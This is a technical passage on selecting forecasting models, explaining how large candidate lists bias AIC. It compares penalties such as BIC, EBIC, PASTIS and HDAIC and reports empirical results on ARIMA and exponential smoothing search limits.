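Adding a useless lag to a model that already has the true order raises AIC by 2 through the penalty and lowers it, through better fit, by a chi-squared amount that averages 1. As useless lags are added one at a time, AIC therefore follows a random walk that rises by an average of 1 per step. AIC selects too high an order only if this walk falls below its starting point. The walk is less likely to be below that point the more steps it has taken, because the upward drift eventually outweighs the random variation.

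Ritei Shibata used random-walk theory in 1976 to find the large-sample distribution of the order that AIC selects. In a later survey, Shibata (1989), in *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection*, notes that this distribution lies entirely at or above the true order. With no limit on the maximum order, the probability of selecting the true one is

P(true order) = exp(−[P(χ²₁ > 2)/1 + P(χ²₂ > 4)/2 + P(χ²₃ > 6)/3 + …]) ≈ 0.71,

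where χ²ⱼ is a chi-squared variable with j degrees of freedom. The first three terms of the sum are 0.157, 0.068 and 0.037, and the whole sum is about 0.34.

The next table compares this with a free choice among the same lags. In both columns, AIC selects the true model only if it leaves out every useless lag.

| Useless lags available | True model found, nested class | True model found, any subset |
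|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 73% | 42% |
| 10 | 72% | 18% |
| 20 | 71% | 3% |

Raising the maximum order of an autoregression from 10 to 20 therefore does almost no harm, provided the series is long enough to estimate the larger models. The number of unnecessary lags is also limited. Woodroofe's *On Model Selection and the ARC Sine Laws* (1982) found that a popular technique for choosing among nested models includes about one unnecessary parameter on average, even in large samples. The random-walk calculation gives nearly the same figure for AIC. AIC selects the right order 71% of the time and averages about three unnecessary lags in the other 29% of cases.

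The best score is also much less misleading. AIC at the selected order averages only about 0.7 points below AIC at the true order, no matter how high the maximum order is, compared with 5.2 points for the subsets of 20 lags.

### Counting the models of each size

These results explain why the total number of models is a poor measure of the risk. Ten lags have 1,024 possible subsets, which is also the number of autoregressions of orders 0 to 1,023. If all the lags are useless and the series is very long, AIC selects the true model 18% of the time among the subsets and 71% of the time among the autoregressions.

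*Gaussian Model Selection with an Unknown Variance* (Baraud, Giraud and Huet, 2009) measures the complexity of a class by how fast the number of models grows with the number of parameters. A class has complexity index (M, a) if it contains at most M × e^(aD) models with D parameters, for every D. A nested class has one model of each size, so a is zero. If the models are subsets of N predictors, there are at most N^D models with D parameters, so a is log N.

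Baraud and colleagues prove that when the index a is below about 0.15, a close relative of AIC selects a model whose expected error is within a constant factor of the best candidate's, apart from a small remainder. AIC has similar properties if the models are small compared with the sample. When the candidates are subsets of the predictors, a grows with the number of predictors and soon exceeds 0.15. The theorem assumes regressions with independent normal errors, so it only approximately describes autoregressions.

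Seasonal ARIMA lists fall between the two. If d and D are fixed, there are 10 models whose orders p, q, P and Q add up to 2, and 286 whose orders add up to 10. That is many more than one per size, but far fewer than the 4,950 ways to choose 2 lags from 100 or the roughly 17 trillion ways to choose 10. Allowing breaks in a series also creates many models of the same size. A single level shift can begin at any of 99 dates in a series of 100 observations, which gives 99 models with the same number of parameters and the same penalty.

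Baraud and colleagues proved that AIC fails for a full subset class with one candidate term per observation. A forecaster faces this class when allowing a one-off adjustment for any date, for example for promotions or strikes. They simulated pure noise 1,000 times at each of four sample sizes and capped the number of adjustments at n/log n. The correct model makes no adjustments and has an error of zero. The table gives the total squared error of the selected model, in units of the noise variance.

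| Observations | Maximum adjustments | Error with AIC | Error with BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| 512 | 82 | 296 | 79 |
| 2,048 | 268 | 1,055 | 139 |
| 8,192 | 909 | 3,830 | 276 |

AIC selected the maximum number of adjustments in every simulation. With 8,192 observations, it adjusted 11% of the dates and so treated almost half the noise as real. BIC made at least one adjustment in 99% or more of the simulations at every sample size.

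The proof shows that the penalty per term must be at least about 2 log n for this class. If the penalty is clearly below that level, the probability of a large number of false adjustments approaches one as n grows. BIC's penalty is half the required size, and AIC's doesn't grow with n.

### The cost of a search in parameters

The same bias can be expressed as a number of missing parameters. In regression, the degrees of freedom of a fitting procedure measure how closely its fitted values follow the data:

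df = [Cov(fitted value 1, y₁) + … + Cov(fitted value n, yₙ)]/σ²,

where σ² is the error variance. If the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the expected squared error on new outcomes exceeds the squared error on the original data by exactly 2σ² × df in total. For a least-squares regression fixed in advance, df is simply the number of coefficients, which is why AIC can use a parameter count. But the formula also applies to a procedure that searches for its predictors first.

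Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, defines the search degrees of freedom of best-subset selection as df minus the average number of predictors selected. For p useless, orthogonal predictors, the formula is

search df = 2 p t φ(t),

where φ is the standard normal density and t is how many standard errors from zero an estimated coefficient has to be for the procedure to keep it. With AIC, t is √2, or about 1.41. The 20 useless lags therefore have 8.3 search degrees of freedom, in addition to the 3.1 lags that AIC selects on average. AIC charges for 3.1 parameters when the procedure has used 11.4, and twice the difference is the 16.6-point bias calculated earlier.

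Searching for predictors adds the most degrees of freedom when the selection threshold is neither very strict nor very lenient. If the threshold keeps every predictor or none, there is no search and nothing is added. With 100 useless predictors, the maximum is nearly 50 extra degrees of freedom, at a threshold that selects about 32 predictors. Tibshirani found it puzzling that the maximum occurs there rather than at 50 predictors, since there are more subsets of size 50 than of any other size, and offered only a tentative explanation.

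There is no such formula for correlated predictors, so Tibshirani estimated the degrees of freedom by simulation. In an example with 20 observations and 10 predictors in two correlated groups, the selected subsets averaged slightly fewer than three predictors but used about nine degrees of freedom.

In another example, 10 of 100 predictors have very strong effects. When the threshold selects 10 predictors on average, the search adds almost no degrees of freedom, because the procedure picks the same 10 in practically every sample. When it selects only five, the search adds more than 30, because many different sets of five fit almost equally well. A strict limit on model size can therefore make the winning score more misleading, even though it reduces the number of candidates.

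Degrees of freedom also depend on how a procedure estimates the coefficients. The lasso also uses the data to choose predictors, yet its degrees of freedom equal the average number it selects, because shrinking the coefficients toward zero exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, propose a modified definition that separates the two effects, so that the lasso's search has its own degrees of freedom. They also find that searching adds many degrees of freedom to regression trees, which look for the best place to split the data at every step.

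Search degrees of freedom are hard to use as a correction because they depend on the true coefficients. Wang and colleagues estimate them by simulating many series from an assumed true model, repeating the whole fitting procedure on each, and measuring the covariances. For a long list of candidates, this requires running a slow search hundreds of times, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how close the assumed model is to the truth.

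### Estimating the bias from the scores

Another approach takes much less computation because it uses only the scores that the search has already produced. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, score models by the expected log density of new data, which they estimate by leaving out one observation at a time. They note that information criteria have the same bias, as do held-out forecast scores.

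Their method starts with each candidate's estimated lead over a simple baseline model. If no candidate is really better than the baseline, the leads should look like random draws from a normal distribution centered on zero. The average of the largest of M such draws is approximately S × σ, where σ is their standard deviation and

S = Φ⁻¹((M − 0.5)/M).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. For 100 candidates, S is 2.58, slightly above the exact value of 2.51, so the method is a little cautious. McLatchie and Vehtari estimate σ from the upper half of the leads, because the leads tend to be skewed and only the upper tail affects the maximum. If the best lead is smaller than S × σ, they treat the candidates as practically equivalent.

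They tested this on simulated regressions with 100 observations. The baseline was a constant mean, and each other candidate added one predictor. At most one predictor had a real effect. When none did, the best candidate's lead over the baseline, averaged over 100 simulated datasets, closely matched the formula for candidate lists of different lengths.

When one predictor did have an effect, the estimated lead with 100 candidates was unreliable until that predictor's coefficient exceeded about 0.3. The outcome had a variance of 1, so a coefficient of 0.3 explains 9% of the variance and lowers the fit term by about 9 points, only slightly more than the 7.3 points typical of the best of 100 useless predictors.

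Forward selection makes a new choice at every step, so the biases accumulate. McLatchie and Vehtari leave the estimated gain from a step unchanged if it exceeds S × σ, and otherwise subtract 1.5 × S × σ. With 20 predictors remaining and σ = 0.8, S is 1.96 and the threshold is 1.57. A best gain of 3.0 is left unchanged, but a best gain of 1.2 becomes 1.2 − 2.35 = −1.15, which suggests that the search should stop. The factor of 1.5 is a rule of thumb based on one published example, so they repeated some experiments with factors of 1 and 2.

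In their main simulation, 15 of 100 predictors mattered. Some small models had better uncorrected scores than a well-regularized model containing all the predictors, but they did not beat it on new data. The correction mostly removed this false advantage, and the corrected scores came close to identifying the point at which further predictors stopped helping. The correction still understated the bias when there were only as many observations as predictors. With more than about four observations per predictor, the bias was negligible even without a correction.

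The correction also worked reasonably well on four real datasets, including one on crime rates and one on sonar signals, though it was too large for the sonar data and too small for some small models on other datasets. Stopping at the best corrected score instead of the best raw score gave smaller models that predicted better. None of the four tests was a forecasting problem, but the paper says the method also works with scores that leave out future observations.

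To check its main assumption, the method fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a flexible model of extreme values, to the largest leads. A high value of the shape parameter, k-hat, suggests that the leads have infinite variance, which would make the normal formula unreliable. The check requires at least 10 candidates. If the check fails, McLatchie and Vehtari recommend the bootstrap or nested cross-validation, which repeats the selection inside each split of the data. Those methods can take far longer than the original search, while the order-statistic correction adds seconds or minutes.

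The formula also assumes that the leads are independent, which we can't infer from a low k-hat. Candidates in a time series list often share most of their lags, so the estimated bias is best treated as approximate.

### An optimistic score and a bad choice

A model with a misleading score isn't always a bad choice. If 100 candidates forecast equally well, the best score is too low by 2.5 standard deviations, but choosing that model does no harm. In the single-predictor simulations, McLatchie and Vehtari found a large selection-induced bias with 100 candidates but a negligible loss from choosing the wrong model.

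The bias can be negligible when one model is clearly better than the rest, because the same model then scores best in nearly every sample, as if the forecaster had fixed it in advance. In the cod liver data, every autoregression with at least one lag had an AIC more than 125 points lower than the AR(0), a gap that luck among six models could not plausibly explain. For a choice between two models, McLatchie and Vehtari consider a difference of more than 4 in expected log density safe, which corresponds to 8 points on AIC's scale.

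Most lists fall between these extremes, with some real differences between models and some noise in the scores. Suppose the true performance of 100 candidates is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each score adds independent noise. The table gives the average lead of the top-scoring candidate over a typical one.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Apparent lead | Real lead |
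|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 |

Even when four-fifths of the apparent lead is luck, the winner is better than a typical candidate. Adding candidates can also improve the choice while making the winner's score more misleading. With a noise level of 1, going from 100 to 1,000 candidates raises the real lead from 1.77 to 2.29 and raises the bias by the same amount. But this assumes the new candidates are as good on average as the old ones. Adding useless lags to a subset search only creates models that forecast worse than the same models without them.

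Forecasters also use the selected model's fit to judge how uncertain its forecasts are, so an optimistic score can cause problems even when the choice of model is harmless. In the example with 20 useless lags, the model AIC selects has a residual variance about 11% below the true error variance, while the variance of its errors on new data is about 11% above the true error variance. A 95% forecast interval calculated from those residuals would cover only about 92% of new values.

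## Penalties that grow with the number of candidates

AIC and BIC apply the same penalty to a predictor whether it was the only candidate or the best of 1,000. Several newer criteria also measure fit by the log-likelihood but raise the penalty as the number of candidates grows. They exclude most false predictors, but they also miss more real ones with weak effects.

### The prior hidden in BIC

BIC gives every model the same prior probability, so model sizes that include more models get more prior probability in total. With 20 optional predictors, there are 20 models with one predictor and 184,756 with ten, so the prior probability of ten predictors is about 9,200 times that of one. With 1,000 optional predictors, the number that matter has the same prior distribution as the number of heads in 1,000 fair coin tosses. This implies a 95% probability that between 469 and 531 predictors matter,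 which few forecasters would believe.

The extended BIC (EBIC), which Chen and Chen introduced in 2008, changes this prior. Foygel and Drton (2011), in *Bayesian model choice and information criteria in sparse generalized linear models*, write the prior probability of a model with k of the p candidate predictors as proportional to

C(p, k)^(−γ),

where C(p, k) is the number of models of that size and γ is usually between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 gives BIC's equal weights. Setting it to 1 gives each size the same total probability and divides that equally among the models of that size. Multiplying the marginal likelihood by this prior, taking logs and multiplying by −2 gives

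EBIC = −2 log L + k log n + 2γ log C(p, k).

Here k counts only the selected predictors, because the constant and the error variance appear in every model and add the same amount to each score. For a nested class the last term is zero, so EBIC reduces to BIC.

The last term adds the largest penalty for the first predictor. With 1,000 candidates and γ = 1, it adds 13.8 for the first predictor, 12.4 for the second and 9.2 for the tenth. Its total starts to fall once a model includes more than half the candidates, so Foygel and Drton also cap the size of the model. Their criterion uses the simpler term 2γk log p, which adds the same 13.8 for every predictor.

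### What the heavier penalty costs

With 100 observations, 1,000 candidate predictors and γ = 1, a first predictor must lower the fit term, −2 log L, by more than log 100 + 2 log 1,000 = 18.4 to enter the model. Under BIC, the threshold is only 4.6. If all 1,000 predictors are useless, the expected number that pass falls from about 32 under BIC to 0.02 under the larger penalty, by the same rough calculation as for the useless lags in the previous section.

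A real predictor has to pass the same test, so under EBIC its t-value (the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error) must reach about 4.3, compared with 2.1 under BIC. A lone predictor must therefore explain about 17% of the variance in the sample, compared with 4.5% under BIC. If a real predictor's expected t-value is 3, which is strong evidence for a predictor chosen in advance, BIC selects it about 80% of the time and EBIC about 10%.

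The count p should include every candidate the forecaster started with. Luo and Chen (2011), in *Extended BIC for linear regression models with diverging number of relevant features*, recommend screening a very long list of predictors, first by each one's correlation with the outcome and then with the lasso, before scoring models. But their penalty still uses the original p. Screening 1,000 predictors down to 50 and then setting p to 50 would leave the 950 discarded predictors out of the penalty.

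### When EBIC is consistent

How large γ must be depends on how fast the list grows. Suppose the number of candidates grows like n^κ. The best of p useless predictors improves the fit term by roughly 2 log p, or 2κ log n. EBIC requires an improvement of log n + 2γ log p, or (1 + 2γκ) log n. The requirement is the larger of the two when

γ > 1 − 1/(2κ).

BIC has γ = 0, so it meets this condition only if κ is below 1/2, meaning that the number of candidates grows more slowly than the square root of n. If there are as many candidates as observations, γ must exceed 1/2. With 1,000 candidates and 100 observations, κ is 1.5 and γ must exceed 2/3.

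Luo and Chen prove that EBIC is consistent under this condition for regressions with independent observations. They compare only models up to a fixed multiple of the true model's size, and they require the coefficient of every real predictor to be large relative to √(k₀ log p/n), where k₀ is the number of real predictors. With five real predictors among 1,000 candidates and a noise variance of 1, this expression equals 0.59 at 100 observations and 0.19 at 1,000. If the number of real predictors also grows with n, γ may need to be larger.

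Time series violate the assumption of independence, but *Graphical identification of structural vector autoregressions through lag exclusions* (Reale, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same threshold holds for selecting the predictors of one equation in a vector autoregression, provided the number of candidates grows more slowly than n. The equations can include current values of other variables as well as lags, and the proof assumes the order in which the variables affect each other is known.

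They also simulated such systems and counted the links between variables that each criterion wrongly included or left out. The table gives the average number of errors.

| Simulated system | Observations | BIC (γ = 0) | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 variables, many weak links | 500 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| 20 variables | 1,000 | 13.2 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 50 variables | 1,000 | 69.7 | 20.8 | 11.7 | 12.5 |

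With 50 variables, BIC included an average of 50.3 false lagged links, while EBIC with γ = 0.5 included 3.4. EBIC missed more real links, 7.2 compared with 4.6 for BIC. A better search would not have fixed BIC's problem, because in all 18 combinations of design and sample size with 30 variables, the search found a system with a lower BIC than the true system.

The choice of lag length needed a lighter penalty. In the seven-variable systems with 500 observations, each extra lag adds 49 coefficients, which raise the penalty by 98 points under AIC and about 304 under BIC. BIC chose too few lags in every run, and the EBIC search that followed averaged 23.5 wrong links, compared with 8.8 when AIC chose the lag length. Lag lengths form a nested list, so there was little search to correct for. A forecaster can sensibly use AIC to set the maximum lag and EBIC to choose terms within it.

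### Polynomial and exponential collections

Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart reached a similar penalty without using a prior. Arlot (2019) recounts in *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* that they asked how small a penalty can be before selection overfits badly. The answer depends on the number of models with D parameters, which grows no faster than some power of D in a polynomial collection but exponentially in an exponential collection, such as all subsets of a long list of predictors.

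The probability that one particular model with D useless terms improves the fit term by more than x is roughly e^(−x/2), ignoring smaller factors. If there are M such models, the probability that at least one does so is at most about M × e^(−x/2). The penalty has to exceed 2 log M to keep that probability small.

For a polynomial collection, log M grows only like log D, which soon becomes negligible beside AIC's penalty of 2D. For subsets of p predictors, M is C(p, D), and 2 log M is roughly 2D[1 + log(p/D)] when D is much smaller than p, so the penalty for each term needs an extra logarithmic factor. EBIC with γ = 1 adds 2 log C(p, D) to the penalty.

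The number of seasonal ARIMA models grows polynomially with the sum of their orders. For the 286 models whose orders add up to 10, 2 log M is 1.1 per parameter, where M is the number of models. For choosing 10 lags from 100, it is 6.1 per lag. The penalty for breaks in a series also needs the logarithmic factor. Arlot cites several arguments for a penalty near 2 log(n/D) per break, where n is the number of observations and D the number of breaks. With 100 observations, this is 9.2 for a single break and 4.6 per break for ten breaks.

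Birgé and Massart also found a way to set the penalty's scale from the data. In a regression with a polynomial collection, the smallest workable penalty is half the best one. A forecaster can raise the penalty gradually from zero, find the value at which the size of the selected model drops sharply, and double it. This avoids estimating the error variance separately. Arlot's main theorem assumes independent errors, and the proofs for richer collections are only partial.

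### PASTIS: setting the error rate directly

*Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics* starts from an acceptable error rate. Its criterion, PASTIS (Parsimonious Stochastic Inference), subtracts k log(n₀/α) from the log-likelihood of a model with k terms, where n₀ is the number of candidate terms in the library and α is a significance level (written as p in the paper and set to 0.001). On the scale of AIC, the penalty is 2 log(n₀/α) per term.

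The derivation builds on the extreme-value argument from the previous section. If there are m superfluous terms and they are uncorrelated, the largest gain in log L from adding one of them has approximately this distribution:

P(largest gain < log m + z) ≈ exp(−e^(−z)).

A false term enters when the largest gain exceeds log(n₀/α). If nearly all the terms in the library are superfluous, m is close to n₀ and z is about log(1/α). The probability that a false term enters is then 1 − exp(−α), which is close to α when α is small.

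The approximation is cautious. With 1,000 useless terms and α = 0.001, the paper's exact formula gives a probability of about 0.00015. But PASTIS's penalty doesn't grow with n, so this probability doesn't approach zero as n increases, and the criterion is not strictly consistent. In practice, PASTIS is still usually stricter than EBIC. With γ = 1 and the same library, EBIC's penalty for a first term doesn't reach PASTIS's until there are 1/α², or one million, observations.

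*Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics* tested the PASTIS criterion on four simulated systems: a noisy version of the chaotic Lorenz equations, a ten-variable linear system, a network of interacting species and a chemical reaction spreading through space. Each method's score was the share of 48 simulations in which it found exactly the right terms. Given enough data, PASTIS scored above 1 − α in every system. AIC and sevenfold cross-validation kept too many terms and failed to identify the true models. The linear system has 91 superfluous terms, and if they were uncorrelated, AIC would leave them all out only about once in six million attempts. BIC eventually identified the true models but needed much longer series. This BIC used the log of the total observation time in place of log n, so the comparison doesn't carry over exactly to ordinary forecasting software.

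Finding the exact equations is a different aim from forecasting, and a library often lacks the true terms. In two further tests, the library contained only polynomials, but the true forces had other forms. PASTIS chose smaller models than the other methods, and its prediction errors were competitive, though BIC's were slightly lower on series of intermediate length.

### A greedy search with a high-dimensional AIC

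EBIC and PASTIS still have to be paired with a search, and their main guarantees concern finding the true terms. Ing (2019), in *Model selection for high-dimensional linear regression with dependent observations*, analyzes a search and a penalty together and proves a result about prediction. The predictors can include lags of the series itself and of many other series. The procedure works as follows:

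1. Start with no predictors, so the current errors are the series itself, measured from its mean.
2. Find the predictor most strongly correlated with the current errors, in either direction, and add it.
3. Refit all the selected predictors together by least squares and calculate the new errors. They are now uncorrelated in the sample with every selected predictor, which is why the algorithm is called orthogonal.
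4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has K predictors, where K is a constant times √(n/log p).
5. Score each model along this path by the high-dimensional AIC (HDAIC) and choose the lowest:

HDAIC = (1 + s k log p/n) × residual variance,

where k is the number of predictors and s is a constant. In a long series, this is close to a penalty of s log p per predictor on AIC's usual scale. With 1,000 observations and 1,000 candidates, √(n/log p) is 12, so the procedure fits a few dozen regressions at most, unless the constant in K is large.

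The guarantee requires a stationary series and a log p that is small relative to n. The sample correlations must all be within order √(log p/n) of their true values, which Ing verifies for a broad class of autoregressions with outside predictors. No predictor can be an almost exact combination of others. The coefficients must also be sparse, meaning that a few large ones account for most of the predictors' combined effect. The table shows how fast the forecast error beyond unavoidable noise shrinks in three such cases.

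| Coefficients, sorted from largest to smallest | Order of the extra error variance |
|---|---|
| The jth is proportional to j^(−a), with a > 1 | (log p/n)^(1 − 1/(2a)) |
| They decline exponentially | (log n × log p)/n |
| Only k₀ are nonzero | k₀ log p/n |

The procedure reaches all three rates without prior information about which case applies, and Ing argues that no forward search with a stopping rule can do better. In the first case, m steps leave an approximation error of order m^(1−2a) and an estimation error of order (m log p)/n. The best number of steps balances these errors, and HDAIC uses the data to choose a suitable number.

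For an autoregression with nested orders, the factor log p disappears because the forecaster doesn't use the data to decide which lag comes next. With a = 1.5, 1,000 observations and 1,000 candidates, the rate is 0.036 for the search and 0.010 for nested orders, ignoring constants. Not knowing the order of the predictors therefore makes the extra error 3.6 times as large.

These rates are for large samples and don't give the error for any particular series. The constant s has to exceed a bound that depends on unknown features of the data, so Ing proposes a way to choose s from the sample. Series with a persistent trend are not stationary, and *Model Selection for Unit-root Time Series with Many Predictors* (2025) covers series that need differencing.

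### Learning the penalty from many series

A business with thousands of series can estimate a suitable penalty from its own forecasts, using the empirical information criterion that Billah, Hyndman and Koehler proposed in 2005. The method withholds the last few observations of every series and fits all the candidate models to the rest. It then tries many sets of penalties, using each set to select one model per series, and keeps the set whose selected models forecast the withheld observations best on average. It uses those penalties to select models for the full series.

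Suppose that adding a trend improves the fit term by 1, 3, 6 and 10 in four series, and changes the error on the withheld data by +4%, +2%, −1% and −6%. AIC's penalty of 2 would add the trend to the last three series, for an average change of −1.25% across the four series. A penalty between 3 and 6 would add it only to the last two, for an average of −1.75%. A penalty of 8 would add it only to the last, for an average of −1.5%. The learned penalty is therefore between 3 and 6. Because the program searches the same list of models at each trial, this penalty also corrects for the search.

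The original version allows a different penalty for each number of parameters. When only a single series is available, it uses artificial series generated by the bootstrap. On data from the M3 forecasting competition, the models it selected forecast better than those selected by AIC and BIC, especially at longer horizons. The 2008 book by Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues includes a simpler version in which each additional parameter adds the same penalty. The idea is now mostly of historical interest.

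### When a heavier penalty makes forecasts worse

The next table compares the criteria for adding a first predictor, with 100 observations and 1,000 candidates. The false predictors column gives the expected number admitted if all 1,000 are useless, and the last column gives the chance of keeping a real predictor with an expected t-value of 3. HDAIC's constant is set to 2 for illustration.

| Criterion | Penalty per term | Required improvement in fit | False predictors | Real predictor kept |
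|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 2.0 | 157 | 94% |
| BIC | log n | 4.6 | 32 | 80% |
| EBIC, γ = 0.5 | log n + log p | 11.5 | 0.7 | 35% |
| HDAIC, s = 2 | about 2 log p | 12.9 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Birgé and Massart, subsets | about 2 log(p/k) | 13.8 | 0.2 | 24% |
| EBIC, γ = 1 | log n + 2 log p | 18.4 | 0.02 | 10% |
| PASTIS, α = 0.001 | 2 log(p/α) | 27.6 | 0.00015 | 1% |
| Empirical criterion | learned | varies | varies | varies |

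Whether the stricter criteria improve forecasts depends on how the predictive information is spread across the candidates. The table compares two cases, each with 1,000 observations and 100 uncorrelated predictors. In the first, five predictors have coefficients 10 standard errors from zero and the other 95 are useless. In the second, all 100 have coefficients two standard errors from zero. The entries show the increase in forecast error variance relative to forecasting with the true coefficients.

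| Rule | 5 strong predictors, 95 useless | 100 weak predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Use no predictors | 50% | 40% |
| Use all 100 | 10% | 10% |
| AIC | 5.9% | 16% |
| BIC | 1.2% | 34% |
| EBIC, γ = 1 | 0.5% | 40% |

With a few strong predictors, EBIC comes close to the best possible result. With 100 weak ones, it drops nearly all of them and forecasts no better than a model without predictors. Each weak predictor reduces the error variance by only 0.4% of the noise variance, far too little for EBIC to keep it, but together they reduce it by 40%. Even AIC does worse than using all 100. Averaging many models is often a better way to use such predictors.

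Reale and colleagues simulated a milder case, using seven-variable systems with many weak links. The number of errors rose when γ increased from 0.5 to 1. Luo and Chen say that finding the relevant predictors and predicting accurately need different treatment when candidates far outnumber observations, and they designed their procedure to find the relevant predictors.

Correlation between predictors can reduce the loss, because a predictor that stays in the model partly substitutes for those the criterion removed. This often happens with neighboring lags of a smooth series, but not with a hundred unrelated influences on sales that are each worth a fraction of a percent.

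## How much accuracy a larger search buys

In theory, adding candidate models can make forecasts better or worse, depending on which models are added. Researchers have measured both the effect and the computing time on tens of thousands of real series. For ordinary monthly data, a short search achieves nearly all the available accuracy, and a very long one makes forecasts slightly worse.

### Accuracy by maximum ARIMA order

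Petropoulos and colleagues took their 50,045 monthly series from the M, M3 and M4 forecasting competitions. They withheld the last 18 months of each series, selected a model for the earlier months by AICc, and forecast the withheld months once. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = (average of |actual − forecast| over the withheld months) / (average of |y_t − y_{t−12}| over the earlier months).

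MASE divides the average error of the forecasts by the average error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month a year before. If sales differ from a year earlier by 20 units on average, and the forecasts miss by 18, MASE is 0.9. Because the units cancel, scores for different series can be averaged.

A similar measure, the mean scaled interval score (MSIS), evaluates 95% forecast intervals. It adds the width of the interval to 40 times the distance by which the actual value falls outside the interval, then divides by the same denominator. Lower is better for both.

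The table shows the results of an exhaustive search at each limit K on p + q + P + Q. The last column is the seconds per series multiplied by 50,045.

| Maximum order K | MASE | MSIS | Seconds per series | All series, on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.962 | 8.97 | 0.027 | 23 minutes |
| 2 | 0.938 | 8.73 | 0.144 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 0.933 | 8.75 | 0.850 | 12 hours |
| 4 | 0.931 | 8.76 | 4.281 | 2.5 days |
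| 5 | 0.932 | 8.80 | 16.065 | 9 days |
| 6 | 0.935 | 8.89 | 48.102 | 28 days |
| 7 | 0.938 | 8.97 | 119.458 | 69 days |
| 8 | 0.941 | 9.11 | 255.347 | 148 days |

Raising the limit K from 1 to 2 lowers MASE by 2.5%, and raising it to 4 lowers it by another 0.7%. The search at K = 8 takes 60 times as long as at K = 4 and gives a MASE about 1% higher, which is also slightly worse than the two-hour search at K = 2. Forecast intervals are best at K = 2, and at K = 8 they are worse than at K = 1.

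These differences are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Petropoulos and colleagues tested them separately at each forecast horizon. Limits of 2 and 4 were never significantly worse than any other limit, and they were significantly better than limits of 6 or more at 61% to 94% of horizons.

### AICc keeps choosing the largest models

Petropoulos and colleagues also counted how often the selected model changed when they raised the limit by one, to K. Each list of candidates contains the previous one, so the selection can change only if a newly added model, whose orders sum to exactly K, has the lowest AICc. Forecasts for all other series stay the same, so dividing the overall change in MASE by the share of series whose selection changed gives the average effect of switching to the larger model.

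| Maximum order K | Share of list with order K | Series selecting order K | Change in MASE, all series | Change in MASE, affected series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 77% | −0.024 | −0.031 |
| 3 | 57% | 65% | −0.005 | −0.008 |
| 4 | 50% | 55% | −0.002 | −0.004 |
| 5 | 44% | 47% | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| 6 | 40% | 41% | +0.003 | +0.007 |
| 7 | 36% | 36% | +0.003 | +0.008 |
| 8 | 33% | 32% | +0.003 | +0.009 |

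The last column is approximate because the published scores have only three decimals. But from K = 5 on, the models with better AICc values than smaller ones clearly forecast worse on average.

At K = 8, AICc selects a model of the maximum size for nearly a third of the series. Models of that size also make up a third of the list, so AICc selects a typical combination of order 8 about as often as a typical smaller one. Because there are so many of these largest models, the penalty does little to reduce how often AICc selects one of them.

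This supports the view that long candidate lists lead to overfitting, but MASE rises by only about 1%. The experiment can't separate the effect of having more candidates from the effect of having larger ones, because a higher limit adds both. Petropoulos and colleagues report very similar results with AIC and BIC, so a moderately heavier penalty was apparently not enough to change the result.

### Eight exponential smoothing models against nineteen

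The ETS results look like much stronger evidence for short lists. The numbers of models are for seasonal data.

| Candidates | Models | MASE | MSIS | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All usable forms | 19 | 1.046 | 2,374.9 | 1.268 |
| Error and seasonality of the same type | 16 | 1.047 | 2,374.9 | 1.023 |
| No multiplicative trends | 15 | 0.947 | 8.3 | 0.797 |
| No undamped trends | 12 | 0.979 | 14.9 | 0.898 |
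| All three restrictions | 8 | 0.942 | 8.2 | 0.365 |

Searching eight models instead of nineteen lowers MASE by 10% and cuts the core time for the whole collection from 18 hours to 5. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes from removing the four models with multiplicative trends, which lowers MASE by 0.099 of the total 0.104. Cutting the remaining 15 models to 8 lowers it by only another 0.5%.

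A multiplicative trend grows by a constant percentage. If sales rise by 10% a month, they reach 5.6 times their starting level after 18 months, while an additive trend with the same first step reaches 2.8 times. AICc measures fit one month ahead, where the two trends are almost identical, so it barely reflects the difference. A few explosive forecasts can then noticeably raise the average error. If the MASE were 100 points higher on 50 of 50,045 series, the average would rise by 0.1.

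The result of comparing 8 and 19 models therefore depends more on four dangerous models than on the length of the list. It also matters little to most users now, because the standard R routine has excluded multiplicative trends by default since 2015.

Petropoulos and colleagues then tested all 337,365 possible ETS lists that include at least one model of each basic kind: level only, trend only, seasonal only, and trend with seasonality. Their list of eight ranked in the top 1%. It was also among the more accurate lists of its size, so its advantage comes partly from which models it includes.

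A search can also use less computation by fitting each model less precisely. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a 2018 study of simple exponential smoothing by Nikolopoulos and Petropoulos, in which a rough search for the best smoothing weight gave forecasts with average accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of a full optimization.

### Google's default limit

*ARIMA_PLUS* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the forecasting system in Google's BigQuery database service. The system first removes holiday effects, outliers, seasonality and sudden shifts in level. It then fits a nonseasonal ARIMA model to what remains, using AIC to choose p and q up to a limit on their sum.

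They tried different limits on 42 public datasets, from hourly to yearly. Raising the limit greatly increased the training time and made MASE slightly worse, so they set the default to 2, which leaves only six combinations of p and q. They say accuracy fell because AIC doesn't directly measure forecast error and because the search optimizes only one component of the forecast.

Using more history improved accuracy more efficiently than a larger search did. Increasing the number of recent observations in the ARIMA fit from 128 to 2,048 improved MASE by 1.86% and took about 58% more time. With the low limit on orders and only 32 observations per fit, the system can forecast 100 million series in an hour and a half.

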